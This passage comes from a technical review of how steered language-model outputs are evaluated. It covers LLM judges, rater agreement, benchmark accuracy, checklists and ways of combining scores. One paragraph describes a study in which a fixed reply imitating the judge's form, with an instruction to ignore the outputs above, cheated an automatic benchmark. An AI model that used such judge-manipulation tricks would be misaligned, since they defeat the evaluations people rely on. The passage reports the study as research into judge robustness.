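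3. The third showed the response with the concept and asked how fully the concept appeared.

Raters scored fluency before seeing the question and could not go back, so a mismatch between the question and the reply couldn't affect that score. Someone who knows that the question was about eggs may feel that the trout reply is badly written, although there is nothing wrong with its English.

This protection works in one direction only, because earlier screens can still affect later scores. A rater who has just marked a text as clumsy may let that impression affect the relevance score. By the third screen the rater also knows the question, and may feel that fishing does not belong in the answer. Xenos and colleagues addressed this by telling raters to ignore whether the concept belonged in the response. The AxBench judge, by contrast, is not given the instruction when it scores the concept.

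Xenos and colleagues also screened the raters with two tests. Each rater had to give a fluency score of 0 to a text that repeated a sentence three times, and a concept score of 0 to an unsteered response that didn't contain the concept. They excluded anyone who failed either test. Neither test checked whether raters could recognise an off-topic answer.

The wording of the second screen is a bigger limitation. Raters were told to ignore whether the answer was "correct, complete or useful" and to judge only whether it was about what the user had asked. They therefore scored topical relevance rather than responsiveness, like the AxBench judge.

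### How far the raters agreed

Only 94 of the responses had more than one rater, and the other 202 had one each. The table gives the agreement between raters on those 94, and the correlation between human and judge scores.

| Score | Exact agreement between raters | Gwet's AC2 between raters | Correlation with the LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 71.1% | 0.780 | 0.194 |
| Adherence (topic only) | 67.4% | 0.796 | 0.548 |
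| Concept | 54.8% | 0.508 | 0.548 |

Gwet's AC2 corrects agreement for chance, using the formula

AC = (pₐ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₐ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. AC2 also gives partial credit for near misses, so ratings of 1 and 2 count as closer than ratings of 0 and 2. This partial credit probably explains why adherence has a higher AC2 than fluency but lower exact agreement.

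Measures of this kind differ mainly in how they estimate pₑ, the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters label 100 responses as on or off topic. Both call the same 90 on topic, and each calls a different five of the other ten off topic, so they agree on 90% of the responses. In Cohen's kappa, an older measure, chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, which gives a score of −0.05. Gwet's estimate for two categories is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, which gives a score of 0.89.

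Xenos and colleagues chose AC2 because most fluency scores were at the top of the scale, and measures like kappa can be very low when scores are that imbalanced, even if raters mostly agree. The choice is reasonable, since a kappa of −0.05 poorly reflects two raters who agree on nine in ten responses. But the raters in the example agree on none of the ten responses that either of them flagged, so raters could reach an AC2 of 0.796 for adherence and still disagree a good deal about which responses were off topic.

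### Agreement with the LLM judge

The last column of the table shows Spearman's correlation, which compares how two sets of scores rank the same responses. It is 1 when the rankings match and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

The fluency correlation is low partly because of a ceiling effect in the human scores, which leaves few differences between responses for the judge's scores to match. People gave 228 of the 296 responses (77%) the top score of 2, while the judge gave 175 responses a 1. People scored only 68 responses below 2, so at least 107 responses received a 2 from people and a 1 from the judge.

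As a simplification, suppose people gave those 68 responses a 1 and the judge gave a 2 to the 121 responses it didn't score as 1. The correlation would be only 0.45 even if the judge also gave all 68 a 1. Xenos and colleagues attribute the low observed correlation, 0.194, to the judge's stricter standard and not to disagreement about relative quality. That standard explains much of the low figure, but 0.194 is still well below 0.45, so people and the judge probably also disagreed about which responses were worse.

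The judge's adherence scores correlate moderately with human scores (0.548), but this figure may understate how good the judge is. Two raters gave the same adherence score only about two-thirds of the time, so a single rater's score is a noisy standard. The judge might agree better with an average over several raters.

People and the judge agreed much more closely when comparing whole methods. They ranked the five conditions in the same order, and both gave the winning projection method an average of 1.01 out of 2. Five conditions can be ordered in 120 ways, so the match is unlikely to be luck and is good evidence that the judge can compare methods. However, the ranking is based on the combined AxBench score, which is 0 whenever the concept is missing, so it may mostly reflect how often each method got the concept into the text.

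Matching averages also don't show that the judge catches individual failures. Suppose ten of a method's 60 responses are off topic and the judge flags ten others. The judge would get the method's off-topic rate exactly right even though every flag was wrong. To test for this, a researcher could take the responses that people scored 0 for relevance and count how many the judge also scored 0. A sample of 296 is small for this test. If 15 responses were off topic and the judge caught 12, the estimated catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to 93%.

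The human scores show that steering made some responses less relevant. People rated the projection method's response at least as relevant as the unsteered one on 59% of instructions and less relevant on the other 41%. They rated it less fluent on 33%. With fewer than 60 instructions, that gap is about five instructions, too few to show that steering harms relevance more than fluency. The 41% also counts a drop in score from 2 to 1 the same as a drop from 2 to 0, so it doesn't measure how many answers were off-topic.

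### A check on easy pairs

*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement between people and a judge, this time on coherence. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, used the *Persona Vectors* rubric, which includes the question being answered. The researchers steered two models towards six personas, such as "evil", "humorous" and "loser", and formed ten pairs of responses for each persona. Each of three people picked the more coherent response in all 60 pairs. Their choices matched the judge's scores in 55, 56 and 54 pairs, an average of 91.7%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

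The responses in each pair were easy to tell apart, because Izawa and colleagues chose pairs in which the judge had scored one response above 80 and the other between 10 and 30. The researchers noticed that the low-scoring responses often had whole words in capitals and no line breaks, which a person can see without knowing the question.

This design can't reveal the error that matters most here, which is a high score for a fluent but unresponsive answer. Suppose the judge gives 85 to an off-topic reply about trout, and the reply then appears beside gibberish that scored 20. People will pick the trout reply as more coherent, and their choice will count as agreement with the judge.

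The check also left out every response that scored between 30 and 80, a range where many digressions may fall. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B was asked how to recycle household items while a prompt and a vector both pushed it towards humour. It wrote a numbered list of tips that repeatedly digressed into jokes about Bruce Willis and *Back to the Future*, and the judge gave it 45.6. People could reasonably disagree about whether that response answers the question, so it would have made a more informative test.

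### Sensible replies and specific replies

Chatbot researchers faced a related problem before LLM judges existed. A bot can avoid mistakes by being vague, and a rater who looks only for mistakes will reward it. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) therefore asked whether each reply from Google's chatbot Meena made sense in context and, if so, whether it was specific to that context. For example, "That's nice" makes sense as a reply to "I love tennis" but would suit many other remarks, whereas a reply about Roger Federer is specific.

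To show why they also asked whether a reply was specific, Adiwardana and colleagues built a bot that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowd workers rated 70% of its replies sensible, but none counted as specific. For DialoGPT, a real chatbot, 62% of replies were rated sensible and 39% counted as specific.

For the specificity question, raters consider whether the reply would fit other prompts equally well, which amounts to a mental prompt swap. This should catch vague replies such as "There are many ways to do that, and the best one depends on your taste." Off-topic steered replies, like the one about trout, are usually specific but don't answer the prompt. The sensibleness question should catch those, because workers had to reject anything out of context.

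Neither question works as well for the remark about anglers, which is specific to boiled eggs and reasonable enough as conversation. Meena's users were chatting and often had no request, so the ratings didn't need to measure whether a reply did what the user wanted. The sensibleness score also mixes relevance with correctness. Workers had to reject factual errors too, so a recipe with the wrong cooking time would fail along with a paragraph about trout.

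People often disagreed even about these simple questions. Five workers labelled each of 1,477 replies, and their agreement averaged 76% on sensibleness and 66% on specificity. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.42 and 0.30 respectively. In pilot studies, more subjective questions lowered agreement, which is a good reason to ask raters narrow questions.

Adiwardana and colleagues also found that versions of Meena with lower perplexity scored higher on the average of the two ratings, with an R² of 0.93. They calculated perplexity for each version as a whole, from how well it predicted replies in a set of test conversations. Their result is compatible with the earlier finding that perplexity is a weak indicator of whether a response is on topic, because that finding concerns the perplexity of individual steered responses.

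### Polished answers to the wrong instruction

Even when given the instruction, an LLM judge can choose a better-written answer that doesn't follow it. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces LLMBar, a test that measures this with 419 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other departs from it, often in better prose.

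The 134 "Neighbor" pairs are the closest to the problem of unresponsive answers. For each instruction, Zeng and colleagues found a similar one that needed a different answer. They paired a weak model's answer to the original instruction with a stronger source's answer to the similar one. For the egg question, such a pair would be a clumsy recipe for boiled eggs and an elegant recipe for poached eggs. The researchers discarded the pairs that judges based on ChatGPT mostly got right, then checked the rest by hand.

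With a plain prompt, GPT-4 chose the right answer in 93.5% of 100 ordinary pairs but in only 64.2% of the Neighbor pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The prompt made a large difference:

| Prompt given to GPT-4 | Accuracy on Neighbor pairs |
|---|---|
| Plain request for the better answer | 64.2% |
| With rules that put carrying out the instruction first | 78.7% |
| With the rules, and reasoning before the verdict | 75.0% |
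| With the rules, after GPT-4 wrote its own criteria and its own answer | 85.4% |

Asking for reasoning didn't help, and Zeng and colleagues observed that the reasoning often favoured the answer that looked better on the surface. Reward models, which learn to score answers from the preferences of people or other models, did far worse. One of them scored the right answer above the polished answer to the wrong instruction in only 17.9% of the Neighbor pairs.

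People found the task much easier. Two members of Zeng and colleagues' team who hadn't built the test agreed on 57 of 60 pairs sampled from the difficult set, which includes the Neighbor pairs. They were experts who knew what to look for and had two answers to compare, so ordinary raters would probably do worse. Because the pairs had to be difficult for ChatGPT, GPT-4's 64.2% accuracy isn't an estimate of how often it judges everyday answers correctly.

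In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted one fixed reply to all 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares each answer with a reference answer. The reply achieved a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5%. It worked by imitating the layout of the judge's form, with an instruction to ignore the outputs above and a fake comparison between two empty answers. This result is less alarming than it looks, because a fishing vector is very unlikely to produce anything like that reply.

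Zheng and colleagues' failed attempts are more relevant to steering. They included fixed replies that only claimed to be accurate, relevant and complete, and these won less than 1% of comparisons. GPT-4 could therefore reject a plainly irrelevant reply when the comparison included a real answer. In steering papers, the judge usually scores one response at a time, with no real answer for comparison. An evaluator could provide one by showing the judge the unsteered response to the same prompt.

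### Current judges

Many steering papers use fairly small judges, such as GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-8B. Several papers from 2026 test stronger judges, but not on steered text, so their results give only a rough idea of what a better judge would catch.

The most encouraging result comes from *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), which used GPT-5 to judge which of two replies was more on topic. A model wrote one reply with the full conversation in view and the other with less context. One of the researchers repeated 80 of the comparisons and reached the same verdict as GPT-5 in 75 (94%). Ties were allowed, so agreement would have been easy if most pairs were equally on topic. In at least one case, GPT-5 also distinguished topic from correctness, noting that a reply stayed on the user's issue but misdiagnosed the cause.

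Judging whether a model followed its instructions is harder, at least when the record is long. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents, had three annotators label 200 samples of agents' work. Three automated judges, including Gemini-3-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed strongly with the annotators on concrete matters such as file reading, but struggled to judge instruction following. The researchers attribute this to the need to track every action through long log files. Short answers don't require such tracking, so this weakness matters more for long steered responses and conversations.

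*RankJudge* (2026) tests several types of flaw, including evasion, which is very close to being on topic but unresponsive. Judges compare two conversations, one with a planted flaw, and must identify the flawed conversation, the turn and the type of flaw. In one example, a user asks how the risks of Monsanto's two business segments are connected, and the assistant evades the question. All 21 judges identified the flaw as evasion, but four picked the wrong conversation and six picked the wrong turn. In another example, the weakest judge labelled a needless refusal as evasion. That mistake would matter little to an evaluator who only wants to know whether the model answered. Two examples can't establish rates, but these suggest that judges recognise evasion more easily than they locate it.

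Judges may also approve answers too readily. *CompliBench* (2026) tests how well judges can tell whether an assistant's turns in a dialogue comply with a set of guidelines. GPT-5 was very accurate on turns that complied but weaker at detecting violations, and most of the other judges had the same gap. A much smaller model trained for the task detected more violations than GPT-5 in every domain tested.

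If judges of steered text have the same gap, overall accuracy won't reveal it when failures are rare. Suppose 95 of 100 replies answer the question. A judge that approves 94 of those, and three of the five that don't answer it, is right 96% of the time but misses most of the failures.

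## Does success on a task show that a steered model is responding?

Success on a task with a known right answer is evidence that a steered model is responding, because a model that ignores the question will rarely produce that answer. Scoring such a task doesn't require a judge to decide whether the response is relevant. The strength of the evidence depends on the task. A model is very unlikely to solve an arithmetic problem by accident, but it can guess a multiple-choice answer, and it can follow a rule about commas while writing about the wrong subject.

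### Right and wrong answers

GSM8K is a set of maths word problems. If steering makes a model write about trout instead of solving the problem, its final number will almost certainly be wrong, if it gives one at all. An unresponsive model can score higher on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so a model that ignores the question and picks a letter at random will be right 25% of the time.

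Suppose a steered model takes a test of 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each. It ignores 20 questions and guesses their answers, and it gets 80% of the others right. It then has 64 right answers from questions it tried and about 5 from guesses, so about 93% of its right answers are real responses. Of its roughly 31 wrong answers, 16 are from questions it tried and about 15 are from questions it ignored. A right answer is therefore good evidence that the model responded, but a wrong answer is poor evidence that it didn't.

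Few steering papers combine tests of this kind with a check on the writing. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, list what 12 steering methods and benchmarks measured besides the intended effect. Five measured coherence, three benchmark performance, and four neither. None is listed as measuring both, but the list is coarse. For example, it puts AxBench under coherence and omits its separate relevance rating.

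Their experiments show that the choice of questions matters too. In one, they steered models to rely on information in the prompt when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. Fluency and scores on MMLU and GSM8K largely held up, but the steered models became more likely to use irrelevant information. In their example, the prompt includes the fact that the Kentucky Wildcats won a basketball championship in 1996, and the question is who won in 1994. The model answers "The Kentucky Wildcats", which is fluent and on topic but gives the winner for the wrong year. A benchmark without misleading statements in its prompts would be unlikely to reveal this.

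### Why short answers survive

A steered model can keep its MMLU score even when it can no longer write a readable paragraph. Izawa and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from their six personas, and compared judged coherence with scores on standard benchmarks. MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where coherence had collapsed. For example, when Qwen2.5-7B was steered to be humorous at a strength of 2, its advice on recycling mostly repeated the word "like" and scored 2.2 out of 100 for coherence.

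Length probably explains much of the difference. If steering gives each token a 1% chance of starting a collapse from which the text never recovers, a one-token answer avoids collapse 99% of the time, but a 300-token answer does so only 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The fixed options also limit what can go wrong. There is no obvious reason why a humour vector would favour B over C, and if the right letter leads by 3 nats, steering that narrows the lead to 1 nat leaves the answer unchanged. Izawa and colleagues didn't test these explanations separately.

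The hallucination persona is a reasonable exception. A model steered to invent facts should become less accurate, so the lower score may partly show that the steering worked.

Perplexity was also an unreliable substitute for judged coherence, even though Izawa and colleagues computed it with the unsteered model. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity worsened about equally whether they amplified or suppressed a persona, but coherence fell much more when they amplified one. In Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity followed coherence more closely.

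These results concern text that breaks down more than text that changes the subject. When Izawa and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B towards the "loser" persona and asked what to tell a team after missing a deadline, its replies became more defeatist and confused as the steering strength rose, but they were still about the deadline. MMLU probably misses fluent off-topic answers, because a model that can still pick the right letter might go off topic when asked for a paragraph, but nobody has shown this directly.

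The choice of measure can also change which steering method looks best. Izawa and colleagues found that steering only three attention heads, small components that move information between tokens, usually preserved coherence better than ordinary steering. But when they amplified harmful personas, ordinary steering sometimes lowered scores less on MMLU and on IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions.

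### Passing a format check

IFEval contains 541 prompts with 25 types of constraint, according to *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026). One type bans commas. Software checks each constraint with fixed rules, such as searching for a pattern or counting tokens, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

A response can pass a check on its format without addressing the user's question. Suppose a user asks "How do I boil an egg? Do not use any commas." The reply "Trout feed best in the early morning. Cast upstream and let the fly drift back towards you" passes a check for commas. "Lower the egg into boiling water, leave it for ten minutes, then cool it" answers the question but fails the check.

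Off-topic text could also satisfy most of the other constraints. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) uses 3,060 IFEval-style samples, which cover JSON formatting, letter case, response language, length, and the inclusion of certain words. Only the 86 word-inclusion samples (about 3%) require particular content, and a model could pass those by including the required word in an unrelated paragraph. The paper also uses 6,690 maths problems, which an off-topic response would almost always get wrong.

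Izawa and colleagues found that IFEval scores fell only modestly under steering, and that coherence collapsed at strengths too low for IFEval to show a problem. This is unsurprising, because a rambling reply can still follow instructions such as writing in lower case or using no commas.

An evaluator can make IFEval more useful by scoring the task separately from the format. *Enhancing Instruction Following* rewrote each prompt into a task section and an instruction section to steer on the instructions alone. The rewriting changed the scores by less than one point. With prompts in this form, software could check for commas while a judge, shown only the task section and the response, decides whether the response completes the task.

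### Accuracy when the model has to reason

MMLU is more demanding when the model must write out its reasoning before it answers. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) required this in *Mind the Performance Gap* when they tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire. A user describes a behaviour, and Auto Steer generates examples with and without it, finds sparse-autoencoder features that distinguish them, and sets how strongly to activate each feature.

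The experiment paired each of 14 steering requests, such as "be funny" and "be concise", with each of 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B answered every pair under four conditions: no steering, the request in the prompt, Auto Steer, and both methods together. GPT-4o-mini scored behaviour and coherence on five-point scales.

| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
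|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no steering | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| 8B, prompting | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| 8B, both | 3.9 | 2.5 | 52.9% |
| 70B, no steering | 3.1 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| 70B, prompting | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| 70B, both | 3.3 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer lowered accuracy by 17.8 percentage points on the smaller model and 12.1 on the larger one, compared with no steering. Izawa and colleagues saw almost no change on the same benchmark. The written reasoning could plausibly explain the difference, because steering can disturb many more tokens before the model chooses a letter. But the two studies also used different steering methods and strengths. Asking the same steered model the same questions with and without reasoning would show how much the format matters.

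The accuracy figures put a rough limit on how many questions the model ignored. Let u be the share it ignored, a its accuracy on the others, and g its accuracy when it ignores the question. Then

accuracy = (1 − u)a + ug

Suppose the 8B model answered the questions it addressed as well as it did without steering (a = 0.641) and guessed on those it ignored (g = 0.25). Then u, the share of questions it ignored, is 0.178/0.391, or about 46%. If it never chose an option when it ignored a question (g = 0), u is 28%. But u could also be zero if the model addressed every question and reasoned worse. For the 70B model, the same two calculations give 20% and 14%.

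Some of the lost accuracy may have had other causes. Sprejer and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it lacked the tag that marks the final answer, even if the model had solved the problem. One of the 14 requests was to be misleading and ambiguous, so a wrong answer in that case could mean that the steering had worked.

The loss in accuracy also varied widely between requests. Steering the 8B model to be educational cut its accuracy to 24.7%, about what guessing would give. Adding the same request to the prompt while steering raised accuracy to 50.9%. Prompting alone did not reduce accuracy overall, so a model can evidently attempt these behaviours and still answer the questions. However, prompted models expressed the behaviours less strongly than models steered with Auto Steer.

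### A correlation of 0.3

Sprejer and colleagues also measured the correlation between coherence and accuracy across individual responses. It was 0.302 for the 8B model and 0.307 for the 70B model. The square of each correlation is about 0.09, so a linear relationship between the two measures accounts for about 9% of the variation in either one.

An example with round numbers shows how weak this is for predicting single answers. Suppose half the responses are coherent and half are not, and that 75% of the coherent ones and 45% of the others are correct. The correlation between coherence and correctness is

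r = (0.75 − 0.45) × 0.5 / √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.31

Since 60% of the responses are correct, someone who calls every response correct will be right 60% of the time. Someone who calls only the coherent responses correct will be right 65% of the time, so knowing the coherence score improves accuracy by only five percentage points.

The actual scores have similar exceptions at both ends. Responses were correct 30–35% of the time when their coherence was near 1, and 70–90% of the time when it was 5. Some of the wrong answers with a coherence of 5 may have been unresponsive, but many were probably ordinary mistakes, since the unsteered 8B model got more than a third of the questions wrong while averaging 4.6 for coherence.

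Even this modest correlation may overstate the link between good writing and correct answers. The lowest coherence score includes responses that go off task or repeat the prompt without answering it, so the score partly measures responsiveness. Incoherent responses also omitted the answer tags more often, which counted as an error. On the other hand, correctness has only two values and coherence has five, so the correlation could not reach 1 even if coherence predicted correctness very well.

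Sprejer and colleagues conclude that coherence loss directly predicts a loss of reasoning ability. Their results support this for averages, but a coherence score poorly predicts whether a particular response is correct. They also tested only the default steering strength, so they couldn't show whether accuracy or coherence fails first as steering gets stronger.

### True answers that say nothing

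A model can also avoid wrong answers by not answering, which matters when researchers steer for truthfulness. They often test this with TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. An answer counts as truthful if it makes no false claim, so "I have no comment" is truthful, and so is a true but off-topic statement such as "Trout feed best in the early morning".

Evaluators therefore also score whether the answer is informative, meaning that it helps to answer the question, and multiply the two scores:

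score = truthful × informative

If truthfulness and informativeness are each scored 0 or 1 and then multiplied, only an answer that is both truthful and informative gets a 1. Suppose someone asks what happens if you swallow watermelon seeds. "They pass through your digestive system" scores 1. "I have no comment" scores 1 × 0 = 0, and so does "Watermelons grow best in warm soil", which is true and close to the topic but doesn't help answer the question. The informativeness score can catch answers that are on topic but unresponsive, provided the judge applies it strictly.

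Evaluators should multiply each answer's truthfulness and informativeness scores before averaging. Suppose half of a model's answers are "I have no comment" and the other half are informative but false. Truthfulness and informativeness both average 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. But no answer was both truthful and informative, so the score should be zero. It also helps to report the two averages alongside the product. If steering raises truthfulness from 50% to 80% while informativeness falls from 95% to 60%, the model has probably started to avoid questions.

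### Summaries and their sources

The source text limits what a summary should contain, even though there is no single right answer. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered 13 models while they summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers. They changed the topic, sentiment, toxicity or readability of the summaries, then compared the results with reference summaries by shared words and by similarity of meaning. An off-topic output, such as a paragraph about trout, would have little in common with a reference summary about the US debt limit.

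To check these automatic scores, they had GPT-5-mini rate summaries from 0 to 1 for fluency and faithfulness to the source. Each row of the table shows the average ratings for 250 summaries. The summaries probably come from steering for readability, since they become simpler as the steering strength rises.

| Strength | Faithfulness | Fluency | Similarity to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
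| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

At a steering strength of 1.5, fluency had dropped by 0.29 and faithfulness by only 0.09, so a fluency check would have given an earlier warning than a faithfulness check. This is evidence against the view that steered text usually stays fluent after the model stops doing the task. But readability is a matter of style, and steering towards a topic or sentiment interferes more directly with what the summary says.

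Braun and colleagues found signs of this when they checked 25 news summaries per setting by hand and counted contradictions of the source. For Llama-3.2-1B, they found 4 contradictions without steering, 10 when they steered towards negative sentiment and 9 when they steered towards positive. For Llama-3.1-8B, the counts were 1, 3 and 4. Steering for readability had a smaller effect, raising the count for Llama-3.2-1B from 4 to 7 in one direction and to 5 in the other. These samples are too small to give reliable rates, but sentiment steering increased the count in both models and both directions.

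One article reported criticism of the airline Finnair over its statements about flying through Ukrainian airspace. When Braun and colleagues steered Llama-3.2-1B towards positive sentiment, its summary of the article began with the claim that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". This is readable and on topic, and it attempts the task, but an evaluator would need the article to see that it is wrong.

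Another summary, of an article about a 55% rise in household energy bills over a decade, came closer to abandoning its subject. The same model, steered away from toxicity, began with "positive trends" in energy and spending, then drifted into repetitive praise of warmth, satisfaction and family relationships. The automatic measure of repetition might have detected this too.

Neither counting contradictions with the source nor measuring similarity to a reference summary is enough by itself. Counting contradictions could miss an off-topic summary, because a paragraph about trout doesn't contradict an article about energy bills. Measuring similarity can penalise steering that works. When Braun and colleagues used prompting alone to get a positive or negative tone, similarity fell slightly, probably because the references were neutral. Each news article also has two references on different topics,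 so a good summary of one topic may score poorly against the reference for the other.

### Checklists for open-ended prompts

Many prompts have neither a right answer nor a source text. For each of these prompts, an evaluator can write a short list of yes-or-no criteria that a good response should meet.

*Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) describes a version of this method. The researchers steered models to follow formatting instructions like those in IFEval. To check whether the responses still addressed the underlying request, or base query, they had GPT-4o write five questions for each query. GPT-4o then answered each question "yes", "no" or "not applicable" for every response and gave a reason.

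This tests the base request, which IFEval's own checks don't. It mattered in practice because the researchers had chosen the layer and strength by IFEval accuracy, which sometimes led them to steer too hard. The resulting responses followed the formatting instruction but were poor in quality, with repeated tokens, for example. The researchers say such cases were not widespread and were more common in the Phi and Mistral models than in the Gemma models.

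A checklist's usefulness depends on its questions. The table applies a made-up checklist to four of the replies to "How do I boil an egg?"

| Question | Trout reply | Anglers pack boiled eggs | Recipe with the wrong time | Recipe with a fishing rod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it tell the user to cook the egg in hot water? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does it give a cooking time? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
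| Is the cooking time right? | Not applicable | Not applicable | No | Yes |
| Is it clearly written? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first two questions separate the replies that answer from those that don't, and the third catches the wrong cooking time. None of the questions penalises the fishing rod. Every reply passes the last question, so it doesn't help to distinguish them. A checklist with several questions like that would give an off-topic reply a respectable score.

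The evaluator also needs a rule for "not applicable" answers. If the evaluator leaves them out of the average, the trout reply scores one out of three, or one out of one if a lenient judge decides that the first two questions don't apply to trout. It is safer to count an item as failed whenever it doesn't apply because the response left something out. The evaluator can also mark one or two items as essential, so that good writing can't make up for a missing answer.

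Checklists are especially useful when the target concept supplies the whole answer. For "How should I spend $10?", a checklist might cover whether the reply suggests a way to spend the money and whether it would cost about $10. If the target concept is the Golden Gate Bridge, a suggestion to drive across it and pay the toll meets both criteria, while a paragraph about its construction meets neither.

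A checklist about the target behaviour can't replace one about the prompt. Sprejer and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini break each steering request into criteria. For persuasiveness, these were a clear argument, an appeal to the audience and a confident tone. A reply to a question about economics could meet all three by making a persuasive case for trout fishing.

Before using a checklist on steered text, an evaluator can give it the same wrong-prompt test as a relevance scorer. If several good responses to the right prompt fail the same item, that item may be too narrow. For example, "Does it say to lower the egg into boiling water?" would fail a good recipe that starts with cold water. If responses to other prompts often pass an item, such as the one about clear writing, that item belongs in a separate fluency score.

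## How can the checks be combined into one evaluation?

An evaluator should combine the checks for each response before averaging, because separate averages can't show whether the same responses passed every check. Papers combine them with a harmonic mean, minimum thresholds, a joint pass rate or a curve of one score against another. All four lose information, and several published versions leave out relevance. The joint pass rate is the easiest to interpret, provided it includes responsiveness and the evaluator also reports the separate scores.

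### Combine first, then average

Suppose a model steered towards fishing answers the egg question twice, and a judge scores each reply from 0 to 2 for concept (c), fit with the instruction (i) and fluency (f). A fluent paragraph about trout gets (2, 0, 2). A good recipe that never mentions fishing gets (0, 2, 2). The overall AxBench score, as before, is their harmonic mean:

H = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f), with H = 0 if any score is 0

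Both replies score 0, so their average is 0, which is right because neither reply did what the researcher wanted. If the evaluator instead averages each of the three scores across the replies first, the averages are 1, 1 and 2, and their harmonic mean is 3/(1 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.2. A method that failed both times would therefore score higher than prompting, which scored 0.894 in AxBench.

Jørgensen and Hansen explicitly state the correct order, which is to compute the harmonic mean for each response and then take the ordinary mean. Xenos and colleagues also combine the scores for each response on AxBench, but on TruthfulQA they multiply the overall percentage of truthful answers by the overall percentage of informative ones. Their steering method raised this product from 51.8 to 80.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. These products are consistent with 44–72% of answers being both truthful and informative before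 steering and 79–90% after it, so steering raised that share by between 7 and 46 percentage points.

Pass rates have the same problem. Suppose 70% of responses contain the concept, 80% answer the question and 90% are fluent. If no response fails more than one check, 60% fail (30% + 20% + 10%) and 40% pass all three. If every response that fails one of the other checks also lacks the concept, 70% pass all three. Multiplying the rates gives about 50%, but that assumes the failures are independent, and steering can easily make the same response both garbled and irrelevant.

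### What a harmonic mean hides

Even when no score is zero, a harmonic mean doesn't show which check a response did badly on. A response scored (2, 1, 2) drifts from the question and one scored (1, 2, 2) barely mentions the concept, but both have a harmonic mean of 1.5.

The average also gives only a range for how many responses failed. On AxBench's scale, a response with no zeros has a harmonic mean between 1 and 2. If the average is m, the share of responses with no zeros must therefore be between m/2 and m (or 100%, if m is above 1). The best steering method tested by Wu and colleagues averaged 0.543, so at least 46% of its responses got a zero for lacking the concept, ignoring the instruction or being unreadable.

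The same ambiguity appears in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026). Cowley, Lau and colleagues made steering vectors for hundreds of temperatures to study how models arrange related ideas. They combine three scores with a harmonic mean, so a zero on any score makes the result zero, a rule they call a "zero gate". At layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, 153 of 400 vectors for temperatures and water words scored 0 at every strength in one comparison. For the numerical temperatures, the prompts asked the model to read an instrument. A reply that gave the wrong temperature and a reply that ignored the thermometer would both score 0, though only the second is unresponsive.

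Subtracting a baseline doesn't solve this. *From Stories to Features* (2026) subtracts the harmonic mean for an unsteered response from the harmonic mean for the steered response to the same prompt. When the target is fishing, an unsteered egg recipe gets (0, 2, 2) and the steered trout reply gets (2, 0, 2). Both harmonic means are 0, so the difference is 0, even though steering has made the reply unrelated to the instruction. The paper also reports the three scores separately, and fluency and relatedness to the instruction both fall as steering strength rises.

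Papers also differ in which scores they combine. *Steerable by Design* (2026) takes the harmonic mean of the instruction and fluency scores, because the researchers treat losses on those scores as damage from steering, and reports the concept score separately. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) takes the harmonic mean of concept and fluency. The trout reply would get 0 on the first measure and full marks on the second. Leaving out the instruction score is reasonable in the second paper, because the model continues neutral openings and has no question to answer, but the two papers' combined scores aren't comparable.

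### Minimum thresholds

For personality traits and emotions, Xenos and colleagues consider only the steering strengths at which fluency and prompt adherence both score above 85 out of 100, then report the highest trait score among them. High fluency therefore can't make up for poor adherence, as it could if the two scores were averaged.

However, the threshold applies to averages at each steering strength, so some off-topic replies can still pass. A minimum average coherence has the same problem. Those replies also count towards the trait score, so a very joyful paragraph on the wrong subject can improve the result.

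The choice of threshold also matters. Xenos and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold of 85 is arbitrary and repeat the analysis at other values. The table shows how much two methods raised the trait score over the unsteered model on each test, averaged across three models.

| Test and method | Threshold 50 | 75 | 85 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, their projection method | +349% | +340% | +321% | +276% |
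| Emotion, PCA | +321% | +292% | +249% | +201% |
| Personality, their projection method | +37% | +33% | +29% | +17% |
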